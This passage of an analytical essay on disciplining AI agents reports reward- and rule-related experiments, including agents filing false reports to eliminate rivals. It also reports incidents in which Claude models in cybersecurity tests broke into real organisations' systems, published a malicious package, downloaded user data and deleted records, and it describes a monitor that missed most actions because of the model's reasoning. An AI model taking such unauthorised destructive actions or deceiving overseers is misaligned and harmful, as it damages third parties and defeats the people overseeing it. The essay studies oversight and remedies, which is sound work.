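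One agent, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Blocking the forbidden actions in advance reduced offences to zero. The researchers had helped design the blocking system, though they registered their hypotheses beforehand and published every run.

The two results are compatible if a sanction works only when it affects what the agent is pursuing. A fine reduced the profit that the simulated firms were pursuing, but for an agent looking for conflict, punishment may have been more conflict. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that experiments often tell agents to maximise a score. A real purchasing agent may have no score for a fine to reduce, only an instruction to buy on good terms and a general habit of being helpful, even to the seller.

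Human responses to punishment are a poor guide to how AI agents will respond. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that having this option lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, though the punishment rules were not identical.

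Graded measures can protect people even when the measures don't deter an AI agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes warnings, limits on how fast an agent can act, suspended privileges and eventually a ban. A speed limit restricts an agent even if it ignores warnings, and alerts the person who runs it.

The clearest support for escalation comes from the narrower problem of false accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report one another for breaking rules. Some models, which the researchers had trained on unrelated bad advice or insecure code, filed false reports to eliminate rivals. When every report led to removal, the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the others in two of three environments.

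Removing anyone who filed a false report was unreliable, and in one setting did worse than chance, because honest agents also make mistakes. The most consistent method scored each reporter's credibility and gave every further false report more weight than the one before:

credibility = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports, f is the number of false ones and k is the strength of the penalty. With k set at 3, a new reporter starts at 2/3, drops to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings. It treats repeated false reports differently from a single one, just as judicial discipline considers whether misconduct is part of a pattern.

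### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had entered three organisations' real computer systems during tests. The company's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names Irregular as the outside company that had built the exercises.

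In each exercise, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional organisation's machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

The immediate need was to contain the problem, before anyone knew why the models had acted this way. As a precaution, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

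Reasonable people could disagree about whether the pause went far enough. Some partners were also using Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards, and on August 31 Anthropic was still preparing rules for them. Some people might suspend that access until new tests were complete, while others might keep it because the partners had legitimate uses for the model and were not misleading it about its surroundings. Temporarily requiring live monitoring would have largely addressed both concerns.

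The intrusions caused serious harm. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, so a body that waited for complaints, as conduct commissions mostly do, would have missed those intrusions.

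Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts to find out how widespread the problem was, and found no further case as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, four of them by Opus 4.7.

The next step is to replace the question of intent. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Its researchers then edited the evidence in the transcripts and ran the models again. In September, Anthropic withdrew its explanation and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

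Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 already identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In Alaska's terms, Opus 4.7 looks negligent because it failed to check an obvious risk, while Mythos 5 is closer to acting knowingly. The second label is open to dispute, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and evidence from inside the model only weakly suggested otherwise. The choice of remedy doesn't depend on which label is right, because a model that keeps attacking as the signs of real harm grow stronger needs correction in both cases.

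New tests then show whether the fault persists. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

The newer models behind the 30% figure acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. It is safer to treat this conduct as evidence of risk than as harmless, especially for models that work unsupervised. A model that drops its restraint whenever it thinks a situation is fake will do damage whenever it is wrong, and Mythos 5 had written that the real internet was simulated.

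The causes suggest that more than one party was responsible. The configuration error was in the outside company's environment. Anthropic had largely relied on that configuration as its only defence and had already described milder forms of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier models.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks made impossible, and earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic released the other, which employees found more usable although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company is now reasonably confident that this choice was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of the impossible-task training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

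These findings support a different response for each model.

| Model | Finding that matters most | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Continued despite stronger signs of real harm | Retrain or replace it; meanwhile, no use without safeguards unless a live monitor can block actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked less when clues showed no authorisation | State explicit limits in its instructions and monitor its actions |
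| Internal research model | Stopped once but usually continued in re-runs | Do not release it; restrict internal use until it passes new tests |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Less thoroughly investigated | Finish the investigation before choosing |

Withdrawing Mythos 5 from every user would be excessive if narrower controls work. The hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. But the controls have to be based on what the model does, not on its written reasoning. One existing monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

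Anthropic's response was broadly similar. When it resumed outside tests, it required sealed environments, explicit limits in the prompt and live monitoring. It also expanded the training that Mythos 5 had lacked.

Whether to fine the companies would be a separate decision. If an authority applied Article 99's factors by analogy, Anthropic's disclosure and its notices to the victims would count in its favour, while its weak defences and the earlier warning signs would count against it.

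### Objections to disciplining AI

Regulators have good reason to direct fines and orders at companies rather than models. Discipline may seem the wrong idea for a product, and it can let a company blame the model for the company's own decisions, such as how to train Mythos 5. The judicial factors are still useful, because product regulators also have to match the measure to the fault. They can compare cases, as courts do, and ask whether something milder has already failed. Unlike a car's brakes, a model can behave differently depending on what it infers about its situation, so investigators need a substitute for the courts' questions about knowledge.

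Developers that judge their own models have the same weakness as judges who discipline colleagues, and they also have a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

Developers should investigate first because they hold the model and the records, so they can contain a fault and start testing faster than anyone else. They can also be self-critical. Anthropic's second account of its incidents was harsher on the company than its first. But Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which the company found only while assembling transcripts for METR to review. An outside body should therefore check the developer's findings and, in serious cases, decide on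 the remedy.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers checking, but Anthropic still chooses the remedy. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Outside oversight also needs good rules about which incidents to escalate. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria on ten cases and identified design patterns that cause such rules to miss incidents systematically.

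The last objection is that withdrawing a model might wrong it if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. The wrong would seem worse if the developer's choices caused the fault. But protecting the public does not always require blame. California can retire a judge for lasting disability without finding the judge at fault, and people a model might harm have a similar claim to protection.

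Uncertainty about whether AI systems have moral status is a reason to prefer reversible measures when they protect people equally well. For example, a developer can withdraw a model but keep its weights, which also preserves evidence. The same uncertainty could change which measures count as more severe. Retraining usually disrupts users less than withdrawal, but it changes the model's weights, and withdrawal does not. If a model had an interest in keeping its present character, retraining might be the more severe measure for the model.
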